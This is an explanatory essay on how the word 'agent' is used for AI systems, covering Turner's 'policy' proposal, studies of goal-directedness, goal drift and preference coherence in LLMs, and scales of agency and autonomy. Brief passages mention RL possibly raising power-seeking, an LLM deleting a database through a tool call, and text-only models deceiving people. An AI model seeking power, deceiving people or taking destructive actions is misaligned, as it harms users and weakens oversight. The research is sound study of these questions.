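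He then considers whether RL tends to produce such planning, and finds less evidence than he had assumed during his doctorate in RL theory. Researchers use RL for games and robots, where behaviour looks autonomous, but he considers this weak evidence. RL can also teach behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, but that may just mean that RL provides feedback in more situations. In many RL methods, the policy's current behaviour determines what it trains on next. This might favour policies that set up their own later actions, though he calls the idea vague. He has only skimmed some experiments suggesting that RL on human preferences increases signs of power-seeking in LLMs, and thinks he might come to find them persuasive. He gives more weight to the evidence from animals, because brains seem to use something like RL and some people do plan towards goals.

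Turner leaned tentatively towards the view that reinforcement learning combines abilities from earlier training and directs them towards goals. He was more confident that avoiding reinforcement learning would not make a network safe, since a network trained only to predict text could also seek power.

Some readers gave better evidence in the comments than he did in his list. One pointed out that ordinary text prediction corrects a network at every token, whereas RL often rewards only the final result. A network that gets one reward after many steps has to learn useful intermediate steps, and general-purpose goals could help it do so. This argument has become more relevant since 2023, because developers now train LLMs on long series of tool calls with a reward at the end. Another reader noted that LLMs learn to imitate human writing, and humans have goals, so a network could pick up agentic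 behaviour before any RL begins. A third expected direct preference optimization, which trains an LLM on pairs of better and worse answers without the trial and error of RL, to have much the same effect on agency. These are reasons to expect planning or to doubt it, but they don't show what a particular network does.

Turner's history of the word mostly agrees with the textbooks. He says that RL researchers did not choose "agent" after studying what networks learn, and Russell and Norvig's use of it for a calculator key in 1995 supports him. He also says that the field calls its trained products agents. This is true of much everyday usage, including for Go programs that have finished training. It is less true of Sutton and Barto, whose agent also learns and has the policy as only one of its parts, so a strict reader of their book would call a trained network with fixed weights a policy.

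Sutton and Barto give the agent the goal of maximizing reward, but this goal defines the problem the agent is meant to solve. A system that solves it badly still counts as an agent. It doesn't follow that a trained network represents reward or would try to get more of it. It is easy to assume that it does, because some people use "RL agent" for a system designed to solve an RL problem and others use it for whatever RL training produces.

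In reply to Turner, one reader argued that a policy cannot be an agent because it is only a function, which something else has to run repeatedly and connect to sensors and a means of acting. On this view, the source code of a very capable AI is not an agent until it runs on a computer. Another reader objected that a sleeping person would then not be an agent either. The first answered that a sleeping person is still a running system, since noise can wake them and they may have set an alarm. The distinction is useful for LLMs because a file of weights does nothing on a disk but can delete a database when run in a harness. A further reply used the causal test to point out that running is not enough, since a thermostat also runs.

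Another reader brought up AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. It uses a "policy network" to suggest moves, then searches through possible continuations and plays the move that comes out best. Calling the whole program a policy is confusing, because the policy then contains a policy network, but Sutton and Barto's definition allows it, since their policies can include a search. AlphaZero is also an easy case for Turner, because its planning is written in the code and nobody has to look for it inside a network.

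The same reader would rather keep "agent" and correct what people associate with it, arguing that it is normal to say an RL agent doesn't necessarily plan ahead, and that changing an established term takes a great deal of effort. Turner replied that nobody needs to coordinate, because each person can start saying "policy", as he had done for a month without trouble. This probably helps people think clearly in private, but it doesn't help them when they read "agent" in other people's papers.

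The bluntest critic called the proposal needlessly pedantic and said it would fail, noting that mathematicians don't ask biologists to stop using "matrix" for something other than an array of numbers. Turner replied that he wasn't demanding that the field of RL change. The critic also had a more practical objection, that replacing "agent" with "policy" throughout a paper on several agents would make some true sentences false. For example, ten identical robots that share one network are ten agents with one policy.

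### Measuring goal-directedness in LLMs

Turner's advice depends on somebody eventually finding out what networks do. Researchers have since tried several ways of measuring it, some based on behaviour alone. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from ability, which MacDermott and colleagues' score does not do. (Tom Everitt worked on both studies, and on the causal test.) They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and calculate it as

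GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model would average 17 cm if it used its full ability, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness (GD) is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it uses its full ability.

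Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the measurement error had a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. They first tested how well each model estimated the height of a single block, then used simulations to predict how well a model with that ability would build towers. They ran every task 30 times for each number of blocks.

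Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to make it fully goal-directed.

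These results suggest that ability and effort are different things in LLMs, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks. The results show less clearly why a model stops measuring. It may have learned in training to keep answers short, and so could be pursuing another goal quite effectively. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. All eight models also date from before mid-2025, and the study left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies.

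A system that pursues a goal should also stick to it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave LLM agents a goal and then exposed them, over more than 100,000 tokens, to competing goals that required incompatible actions. All the agents tended to drift further from the assigned goal when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure. The study found signs that they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the text.

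Newer models are better at keeping to a goal, but they can still drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested them in a simulated stock market, where their goal was to maximize a hedge fund's profits. They kept to the goal well under pressure, but when they started from the record of a weaker model that had already drifted, they often continued the drift. A decision-theoretic agent would use the earlier trades only as evidence about the market or its instructions. The most likely explanation is that the model partly continues the pattern in front of it, although it might also take the record as a sign of what its user really wants.

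Other researchers have looked for goals that LLMs have without being given them in a prompt. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between pairs of possible outcomes and checked whether a utility function could describe the choices. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, compared with 25% for choices made by tossing a coin. The paper concluded that LLMs develop coherent value systems that guide their actions.

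Ajayi and colleagues tested whether those preferences extend to new cases. For each of 100 of the outcomes, they had an LLM write seven versions, ranging from much less attractive to much more attractive. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. So in each set of seven comparisons with the same unrelated outcome, the model should choose each version at least as often as the less attractive one before it. A model that chose the fourth version in 50% of trials and the fifth in 48% failed that set.

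The 16 model configurations passed an average of only 59.5% of the sets, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared the steps of a single ladder directly, they ordered them correctly about 97% of the time. Larger models were not reliably better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the sets, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. Reasoning raised their pass rates to 58.6% and 74.3%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

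This weakens the claim that coherent values emerge with scale, but the pass rate is a rough measure of coherence. A set fails if the rate at which a model chooses the ladder's version dips even slightly, but it can pass even if that rate never rises. A model that always rejected that version, however attractive, would pass every time. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, and its average curve was notably flat. For all three GPT-5.4 sizes, reasoning raised the pass rate but lowered the share of sets in which the choices clearly followed the steps. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore be indifference to the steps.

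The same data come close to testing Turner's question. The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained to predict text. Ajayi and colleagues scored this version from its probabilities and the others from their answers, so the low score doesn't show that later training created the coherence. Probabilities vary slightly from step to step, which makes small dips more likely, while definite answers often tie. Later training also includes more than RL. A fair test would measure one model in the same way just before and just after RL.

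Neither study of preferences shows that the models act on their preferences. A model could consistently rank world peace above a new car without ever pursuing either.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closest to providing the evidence Turner wanted, because they also looked inside the network. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate square mazes of 7 to 15 cells a side towards a goal shown in the prompt. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a bias towards one direction.

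When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A system that valued keys only for opening doors wouldn't do this. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games that keys mean progress.

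They then trained small separate networks, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. One probe reconstructed a rough map of the maze, labelling about 70% of the cells correctly. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to this map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, like the move of the mouse that goes left because it is mistaken about the cheese. However, the moves fitted the real maze slightly better overall than they fitted the map, which is hard to explain if the map represents what the model believes. Arghal and colleagues attributed this to the probe, which was limited to one exact position for the model and one for the goal. Allowing several candidate positions improved the fit, though it also gave each move more chances to count as right.

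Another probe, designed to detect plans, correctly predicted the model's next move 66% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, against 25% for a random guess. It was much less accurate for longer plans. Its best result for the exact first five moves was 7.3%, using activity recorded before the reasoning began, which is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the starting point was elsewhere. Replacing one layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced all the layers at once, either where it read the maze or just before it gave its move. Replacing everything the network has computed about a maze is much like showing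 it another maze, so this result doesn't establish whether the model uses the map to plan. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal question open, and until somebody answers it, Turner would still call GPT-OSS-20B a policy.

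## Agency as a matter of degree

Turner's question about GPT-OSS-20B has a yes-or-no answer, at least in principle. Many researchers would rather ask how agentic a system is, because they can then compare systems without first deciding which are agents.

The test-repair loop shows why treating agency as a matter of degree is attractive. Its developer can lower the limit from 50 rounds to 49 without changing anything important, and can keep lowering it until the LLM gets a single tool call. Willison's definition puts the line between two rounds and one, because with only one round no result returns to the LLM. That rule is clear, but it separates two programs that do almost the same thing and groups the two-round program with one that works unattended for hours.

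In a 2024 letter to readers, *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng defended the adjective "agentic". He could not recall senior researchers ever telling someone that an algorithm was not really machine learning. Even linear regression, which Legendre and Gauss used in the early 1800s, counts as machine learning. Some statistics departments, by contrast, had said about 20 years earlier that machine learning wasn't really statistics. Ng thinks this is partly why machine learning developed mainly in computer science.

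He did not want people who build agents to make the same mistake. A model prompted once is clearly not an agent, he wrote, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is, but there is a gray zone in between. If systems are agentic to different degrees, everyone working in the gray zone can be included, and newcomers can start with a simple workflow and build up.

Ng's history supports using "agent" inclusively better than it supports treating agency as a matter of degree. Nobody calls linear regression "somewhat machine-learning", because the field used "machine learning" as a broad noun. Ng also took "agentic" as a sign that a writer understood the technology, since mainly technical people used the word in 2024. About a year later OpenAI was calling a consumer product an "agentic system", so the word was no longer a reliable sign.

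### What the degree is a degree of

Researchers who study the risks of AI have a more practical reason for grading systems, because the amount of supervision a system needs may depend on how agentic it is. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to compile a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system would need only the topic, so the person would have less work but also less chance to notice that the system had missed an important paper. Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but the researchers insist that people remain responsible for any harm.

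Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar position the same year in *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*. They saw no clear line between "agents" and models like GPT-4, so they graded systems by their "agenticness", which Whitt later called "agenticity". A system has more of it the more complex its goals and environment are, the better it adapts, and the less supervision it needs. For example, a program that plays any board game expertly handles a more complex environment than one that plays only chess.

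In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) collected the factors that lead people to call a system more agentic, rather than proposing another definition. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) went furthest towards measurement, grading each of four properties from 0 to 5. The table compares their dimensions with those of Bent, whose definition also includes a minimum standard.

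| What varies | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without supervision | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Less user supervision | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Pursuing goals | Goal-directedness; underspecification | Goal complexity | Complex goals, without instructions on method | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour |
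| Dealing with the environment | – | Environmental complexity | Complex environment | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
| Coping with change | – | Adaptability | Unexpected changes | – | Learning and adaptation |
| Continuity over time | Long-term planning | – | Long time horizon | – | Temporal coherence |
| Range of tasks | – | – | Range of tasks and domains | Generality | – |
| Construction and interface | – | – | Tool use, planning, control flow driven by an LLM; instructions in natural language | – | – |

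All five lists include acting without supervision and something about goals, but they disagree about whether the range of tasks a system can do should count. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality one of their dimensions, whereas Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from it. Yet Shavit and colleagues' idea of goal complexity seems to include generality, because it covers the range of goals a system can achieve, and they rate a board-game program higher if it can play more games.

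Only Kapoor and colleagues count how a system was built towards how agentic it is. By their factors, a program whose control flow comes from an LLM is more agentic than one that follows fixed code, even if both make the same edits. This criterion suits developers for the same reasons that they define agents by control flow, but an outsider who sees only the edits can't apply it.

No column of the table includes the ability to talk to and coordinate with other agents as a dimension. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* collected attributes from 21 scholarly works, several of which name this ability. Wooldridge and Jennings required something like it in 1995.

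### Scores and weights

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems: AlphaGo, which plays Go; ChatGPT-3.5 without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; and a self-driving Waymo car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

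They present the scores as profiles and don't add them up, which is wise because a ranking would depend heavily on the weights. Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT and AlphaGo on every dimension, and the car scores higher than AlphaGo on every dimension, so those three comparisons hold under any weights. The other three depend on the weights. If all dimensions count equally, the car leads Claude by 14 points to 13, but if generality counts three times, Claude leads by 19 to 18. If generality doesn't count at all, the car scores at least as high as both language models on every remaining dimension, so it ranks above them however those dimensions are weighted.

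Some of the weighting has already happened inside the scores. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a system that only observes a score of 0. For the rest, their matrix amounts to

efficacy = impact + environment − 1

where impact runs from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive), and the environment is 1 if simulated, 2 if mediated and 3 if physical. A robot with very limited abilities therefore scores 3, and so does a program with complete control of a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these judgements heuristics and say that the weightings may need adjusting.

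The environments are also hard to apply to software. In a mediated environment, a person has to turn the system's output into real effects, as when somebody follows a chatbot's advice. An LLM can delete a company's customer database through a tool call without such a person, but it isn't handling a physical object, and the database isn't a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in the mediated environment but note that it can act more directly through tool calls.

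Even with these problems, dimensions do settle some disagreements. Two people who argue about whether a Waymo car is an agent may agree on all four of its scores and find they have nothing left to argue about. But they have to start arguing again if somebody asks them to rank systems or list which ones are agents.

Anyone who compiles such a list needs a threshold. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopted the four characteristics of Chan and colleagues and included systems that show a combination of them "to some significant degree", which leaves open how much is significant. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses the four components of agenticness from OpenAI's white paper, yet concludes that ChatGPT alone would not count as agentic. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) used four yes-or-no criteria to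 select 22 "agentic" systems. One criterion, public availability, was included for practical reasons and presumably has nothing to do with agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also set a threshold, since they say that an entity that has no goal or cannot influence its environment is not an agent.

### Bent's minimum standard

Bent combines a threshold with degrees. She was responding to a literature in which, for example, two papers at the same conference could both be about "agents" and have almost nothing else in common. In her proposal, a system is an agent only if it meets three requirements:

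- environmental impact: it takes actions that change its environment in a meaningful, persistent and measurable way;
- goal-directed behaviour: it pursues objectives through several planned steps, and its goals adapt to the environment "rather than having fixed optimization targets";
- state awareness: it keeps and updates some representation of the environment, which influences its decisions and persists between interactions.

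A system that passes then gets a rating of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions. Bent illustrates the levels with examples and scores several systems, including an ordinary vacuum-cleaning robot and the LLM-controlled characters of Smallville, a simulated town.

| Dimension | Example at threshold level | Example at advanced level | Vacuum robot | Smallville characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
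| Environmental interaction | A factory arm that picks up parts from set places | A household robot that cooks | Threshold | Intermediate to advanced |
| Goal-directed behaviour | A program that reorganises part of a warehouse as stock changes | A teaching system that forms its own learning objectives for a student | Threshold | Intermediate |
| Temporal coherence | A smart home that remembers recent preferences | A research system that connects results months apart | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |
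| Learning and adaptation | A document classifier that improves through periodic retraining | A traffic system that carries lessons from one district to another | Its weakest dimension: it cannot improve with experience | Intermediate |
| Autonomy | A trading program with preset responses to known errors | A factory controller that works out how to recover from new failures | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |

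The robot gets intermediate scores for temporal coherence, because it stores maps and its charger's location, and for autonomy, because it can clean alone and return to the charger when its battery runs low. A reader learns more from such profiles than from an argument about whether a vacuum cleaner is an agent. However, Bent calls the scores purely illustrative, and the requirements work poorly for some ordinary cases.

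Bent excludes static expert systems, which draw conclusions from a fixed set of rules, partly because they cannot learn. But learning is not one of the three requirements, and her vacuum robot can't learn either. A better reason would be that an expert system only gives advice and so changes little in its environment, though this would no longer apply if the same rules controlled a valve.

The phrase about fixed optimization targets is a bigger problem. A standard reinforcement learning agent has such a target, its expected return, so a literal reading would exclude most of the systems that RL researchers call agents. Bent is unlikely to intend this, since she criticises definitions based on LLMs for overlooking the rest of the field. She may mean only that a system must adapt its intermediate goals, as her warehouse program does when it keeps one main goal and changes how it pursues it.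 AlphaGo would then count as an agent because it searches ahead, but Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot probably still would not, because its policy just assigns an action to each battery level. It is hard to see why the vacuum cleaner should count and the robot should not, since both have one fixed objective and both go back to recharge.

Bent treats LLMs with tools as an edge case, although most builders treat them as the standard one. The test-repair loop meets the first requirement, because its edits persist. The second requirement is goal-directed behaviour "beyond simple pattern matching", but Bent doesn't say how to recognise it, which is the hardest part of the question, as the experiments with mazes and block towers showed. Whether the loop meets the third requirement depends on what counts as an interaction. The record of the run persists between tool calls but disappears when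 the developer closes the session, unless the harness saves notes.

Other researchers would also put the minimum elsewhere. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, since they affect only the product they are making. Bent uses a factory arm as an example of interaction that meets her threshold, though the arm would also have to satisfy her other requirements to be an agent. Her original minimum excludes reactive agents, which respond by rule and keep no internal picture of the world, but a year later Lassiter and Bent listed them as one of three common kinds of agent.

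### The objections Bent answers

Bent expects researchers like Ng to object that a stricter definition would stifle creative work. She replies that the word has become so broad that it now hinders discussion, and that her dimensions allow many kinds of system. Losing a name rarely stops research, but Ng's example of the statistics departments suggests that it can affect where the research happens and who gets the credit.

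A second group might say that five dimensions oversimplify complex systems. Bent answers that she does not reduce agenticness to a binary property and that researchers can add dimensions later. However, her minimum requirements are binary, which is in tension with her first point. Bent also wants profiles partly so that people can compare systems, and adding a sixth dimension would make this harder by leaving every earlier profile incomplete.

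The last objection is that a decentralised field is unlikely to change its habits for the sake of a definition. Bent hopes that researchers will adopt hers voluntarily where it proves useful, for example by stating in a paper which dimensions they are studying. She thinks the confusion does more harm than the change would.

Lassiter and Bent have since tried to make the dimensions measurable by matching them with existing tests. One measure of navigation, which they file under environmental interaction, is

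SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ)

*N* is the number of attempts, *S*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and *p*ᵢ is the length of the path taken. A robot that walks 20 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.5 for that attempt. This is a good measure of navigation, but a robot that improves from 0.5 to 0.9 is better at finding its way and not obviously more of an agent. Shavit and colleagues kept agenticness separate from performance for this reason, though the two are hard to separate when someone tries to quantify agenticness.

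### Levels of autonomy

One way to avoid the problem of weights is to grade a single dimension, as engineers have done for decades. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the practice began with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation came later, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from them. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has five levels for programming work, AL0 to AL4, and relates them to Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

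*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, names each level after what is left for the user to do:

1. an operator directs everything;
2. a collaborator shares the planning and the work;
3. a consultant gives advice when the agent asks for it;
4. an approver steps in only for failures and risky actions;
5. an observer can watch the agent and switch it off.

The test-repair loop is at level 4, with the developer as approver, if the harness asks for her permission before each risky command. It is at level 5, with the developer as observer, if she turns off these requests. The model and the tools are the same in both cases, so the level describes an arrangement between a system and its user. This makes the scale fairly easy to apply.

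A high level does not imply that the system is powerful. Feng and colleagues put Voyager, which plays Minecraft, at level 5 and Devin, a commercial programming system, at level 4, though Devin can presumably do more damage. The labels can also mislead. OpenAI's Operator is at the collaborator level, one above "operator". In another well-known scale, part of Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, the consultant is the AI rather than the user, and the highest level is named "agent".

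*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) measures autonomy in a different sense, asking whether a system does anything when nobody has asked it to. It scores seven dimensions from 0 to 5, once while a user is engaging with the system and once while the system is idle. To reach level 4 when idle, a system must stay active after all prompts, schedules and outside events that might trigger it are removed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 2.29 when active and 0.57 when idle, and all of the idle score came from runs that users had scheduled. Presgraves would therefore call a system minimally agentic if it can complete a very long task but never starts one. Shavit and colleagues, who explicitly separate agenticness from self-motivation, would rate the same system highly.

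Presgraves's results need independent confirmation. Airi, a companion program, was the only one of the six systems to pass the idle test, with averages of 3.71 and 3.86. Presgraves built Airi and observed it for about eleven months. He was also the only rater, and he scored the other five systems mostly from public documents.

### Whether raters agree

Nobody seems to have published a study in which several people independently scored the same AI systems on Bent's dimensions or on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Studies of agreement on related questions have had mixed results.

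The closest example is probably *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), which used a five-level scale to grade how much of a task people had delegated to an AI. The ratings matched exactly in only half the cases but never differed by more than one level. That may be good enough for studying trends, but it is less reassuring for a rule that applies from level 4 upwards, because a one-level difference could decide whether the rule covers a system.

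In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts judged how much human involvement various work tasks need. Their agreement was 0.511 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The study added reviews when ratings of a task were too far apart, so the experts' initial judgments may have differed more.

People agreed least when they had to recognise agency in a conversation. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters looking for signs of agency in what chatbots wrote agreed 71.68% of the time, but alpha was only 0.249. Together these figures imply that raters would have agreed roughly 62% of the time by chance. Alpha can be low even when raters usually agree if one answer is much more common than the other, as it was for most behaviours in that study. Annotators agreed more in *Investigating Agency of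 LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (2023), where they rated features such as intentionality and motivation in conversations between human designers. Their kappa, a similar measure, ranged from 0.42 to 0.53.

None of these studies graded an AI system as a whole, so they give only a rough idea of how well raters would agree on Bent's levels. Raters would probably agree more often on what they can check in a log, such as whether the harness requests approval before each edit, than on whether a system's goals are intermediate or advanced.

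## Other names, and the case for leaving the word alone

If people can't agree on how agentic a system is, they could use another word for it. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers introduced at least six other names for software built around an LLM. Most of these names describe how the software works rather than what it achieves or for whom.

### Six other names

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, used "cascade" for a program in which some of the values are pieces of text that an LLM produces with a certain probability. This lets a developer apply the rules of probability to the whole program. If *Q* is an error message, *T* is the LLM's diagnosis and *A* is its correction, then

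P(*A* | *Q*) = Σ P(*A* | *Q*, *T*) × P(*T* | *Q*)

where the sum runs over all possible diagnoses. Suppose the LLM blames rounding 70% of the time and a missing value 30% of the time. It proposes a certain edit with probability 0.8 after the first diagnosis and 0.1 after the second. The overall probability of that edit is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. A real LLM can write far too many different diagnoses to add up, so in practice programs use one likely diagnosis, or sample several and take the most common answer.

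A cascade can contain loops and tool calls, so the term covers everything that builders now call an agent. Dohan and colleagues used "agents" only in passing, for example to describe the two sides in a game of Twenty Questions, both played by an LLM.

Few people seem to use "cascade" in this sense now. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) has the same main title but uses the word for a way to save money, a sense computer vision researchers had known for two decades. A cheap model handles each input first, and a rule determines whether it also goes to a more expensive one. If the cheap model costs 1 cent per input, the expensive one costs 10 cents, and a fifth of the inputs go to both, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 cents.

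*Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) focuses more on what keeps track of the work. In an LLM program, ordinary code stores the results so far and determines the next step, and each call shows the LLM only what that step requires. To answer questions such as whether the members of the band The Police could make lawful arrests, the paper's example program first has to find the relevant paragraphs in a large collection. When asked directly whether a paragraph was relevant, the LLM was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The code instead measured the probability the LLM assigned to the question after each paragraph, which ranked the right paragraph first out of 100 in 79% of cases. The LLM couldn't have done this alone, because it has no access to the probabilities of its own output.

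People still talk about programs in this way. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes tools that compile "prompt programs" by searching for the best wording. But it calls its example of an application with several prompts a "customer-support agent".

*Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) gives a name to the model rather than to the program around it. An augmented language model still only predicts missing tokens, but it can break a problem into parts or use tools whose output becomes part of its context. The paper strictly defines an action as calling a tool that affects the virtual or physical world and observing the result, but acknowledges sometimes using the word for any use of a tool. It also expects progress towards language models as "autonomous agents". Anthropic still uses "augmented LLM", though only for the component from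 which developers build workflows and agents.

"Language agent" has had two nearly opposite meanings. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) used it for machine learning systems that can only output natural-language text, such as GPT-3. They contrasted these with "delegate agents", which take physical actions on a person's behalf, but conceded that the distinction was fuzzy because somebody could connect the text output to a machine. They wanted to show that a system that could only write could still do harm, for example by deceiving people.

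Two years later, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used the same name for systems that place an LLM in a feedback loop with an external environment. Unlike the 2021 sense, this one includes the test-repair loop and excludes a chatbot without tools. Sumers and colleagues complained that papers on these systems each used their own terms for processes such as "tool use" and "actions", which made the systems hard to compare. To provide a common vocabulary, they described each system by its memory, its possible actions and its procedure for choosing among them.

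This scheme comes from cognitive architectures, older programs that imitate human thought with rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". In one early example, a thermostat agent has a rule that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off. An LLM similarly replaces a prompt *X* with *X* followed by a continuation *Y*, but it has learned a probability for each *Y* instead of following written rules. The 2023 meaning is still in use, as in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), which cites LangGraph, a LangChain product for building "language agents as graphs".

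"Scaffolded LLM" became popular among people who write about AI safety. *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, a blog post from April 2023, compares the LLM to a computer's processor, its prompt to working memory, and a searchable database to a disk. The scaffolding is the code that chains calls to the LLM together, like a program running on the processor. According to a footnote, the post avoids the rival term "agentized" because, although agents were "hot right now", the idea was broader and not every such program needs to be an agent. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, from the same month, proposed another name, "language model-driven cognitive architectures".

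The last of the six, "compound AI system", came from the Berkeley AI Research blog, according to *What Are Compound AI Systems?* by the software company Databricks. It means a system that combines several interacting components to handle a task. The name attracted enough interest for a *Compound AI Systems Workshop* (2024), whose panel included Harrison Chase of LangChain. It has also spread to policy. *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends watching "compound system innovations" for early signs of what leading models will be able to do. Databricks lists agents among the possible components, alongside models and tools, so a company that adopts the new name still has to define "agent".

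### Why "agent" prevailed

Nobody seems to have studied why "agent" became the usual name, so any explanation is conjecture. One clue is which programs the other names cover. The table shows this for the four programs for the failing test. They range from the single call, which only gives advice, to the tool loop, in which the LLM chooses every step.

| Name | Single call | Fixed chain | Router | Tool loop |
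|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model cascade (2022 sense) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Augmented language model | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compound AI system | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffolded LLM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LLM program | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language agent (2023 sense) | No | No | No | Yes |

Schlag and colleagues wanted each call in an LLM program to include only what that step needed. The tool loop sends the LLM the full history every time, so it is not an LLM program in their sense. Of the six names, only "language agent" refers specifically to the tool loop, and it already contains the word "agent". People who wanted to talk about tool loops in particular may have had no better word than "agent".

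Timing probably mattered too. In April 2023, many people were trying AutoGPT, which puts an LLM in a simple loop and gives it a goal. The post on scaffolded LLMs says that agents were already "all the rage". "LLM program" appeared a month later and "compound AI system" the following year, when people who built these systems already called them agents. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because "cascade" and "augmented language model" came before AutoGPT and "agent" still became the more common name.

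"Agent" also had a long history in AI. Sumers and colleagues presented language agents as the latest LLMs applied to the existing field of agent design, and cited Russell and Norvig. Anyone who adopted the word could therefore draw on decades of work on memory, planning and learning. Sellers may have liked it for a different reason. Customers who hear "agent" think of someone who will do a job, while from "compound AI system" they learn only that the product has several parts. This explanation seems plausible, but the effect of marketing would be hard to separate from that of the word's other advantages.

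### Adding a word instead of replacing one

A less ambitious fix is to keep "agent" and add a qualifier. In August 2025, Willison still avoided the word on its own because he found it "infuriatingly vague", but he grudgingly accepted it with a prefix that specified the kind of agent. Google had just described Jules, a service that works on a program in the background and proposes changes, as an "asynchronous coding agent". Willison liked the phrase enough to make it a tag on his blog. Six weeks later he decided that "agent" alone had become useful, but he kept using "coding agent", and in March 2026 he defined coding agents as agents that can both write and execute code.

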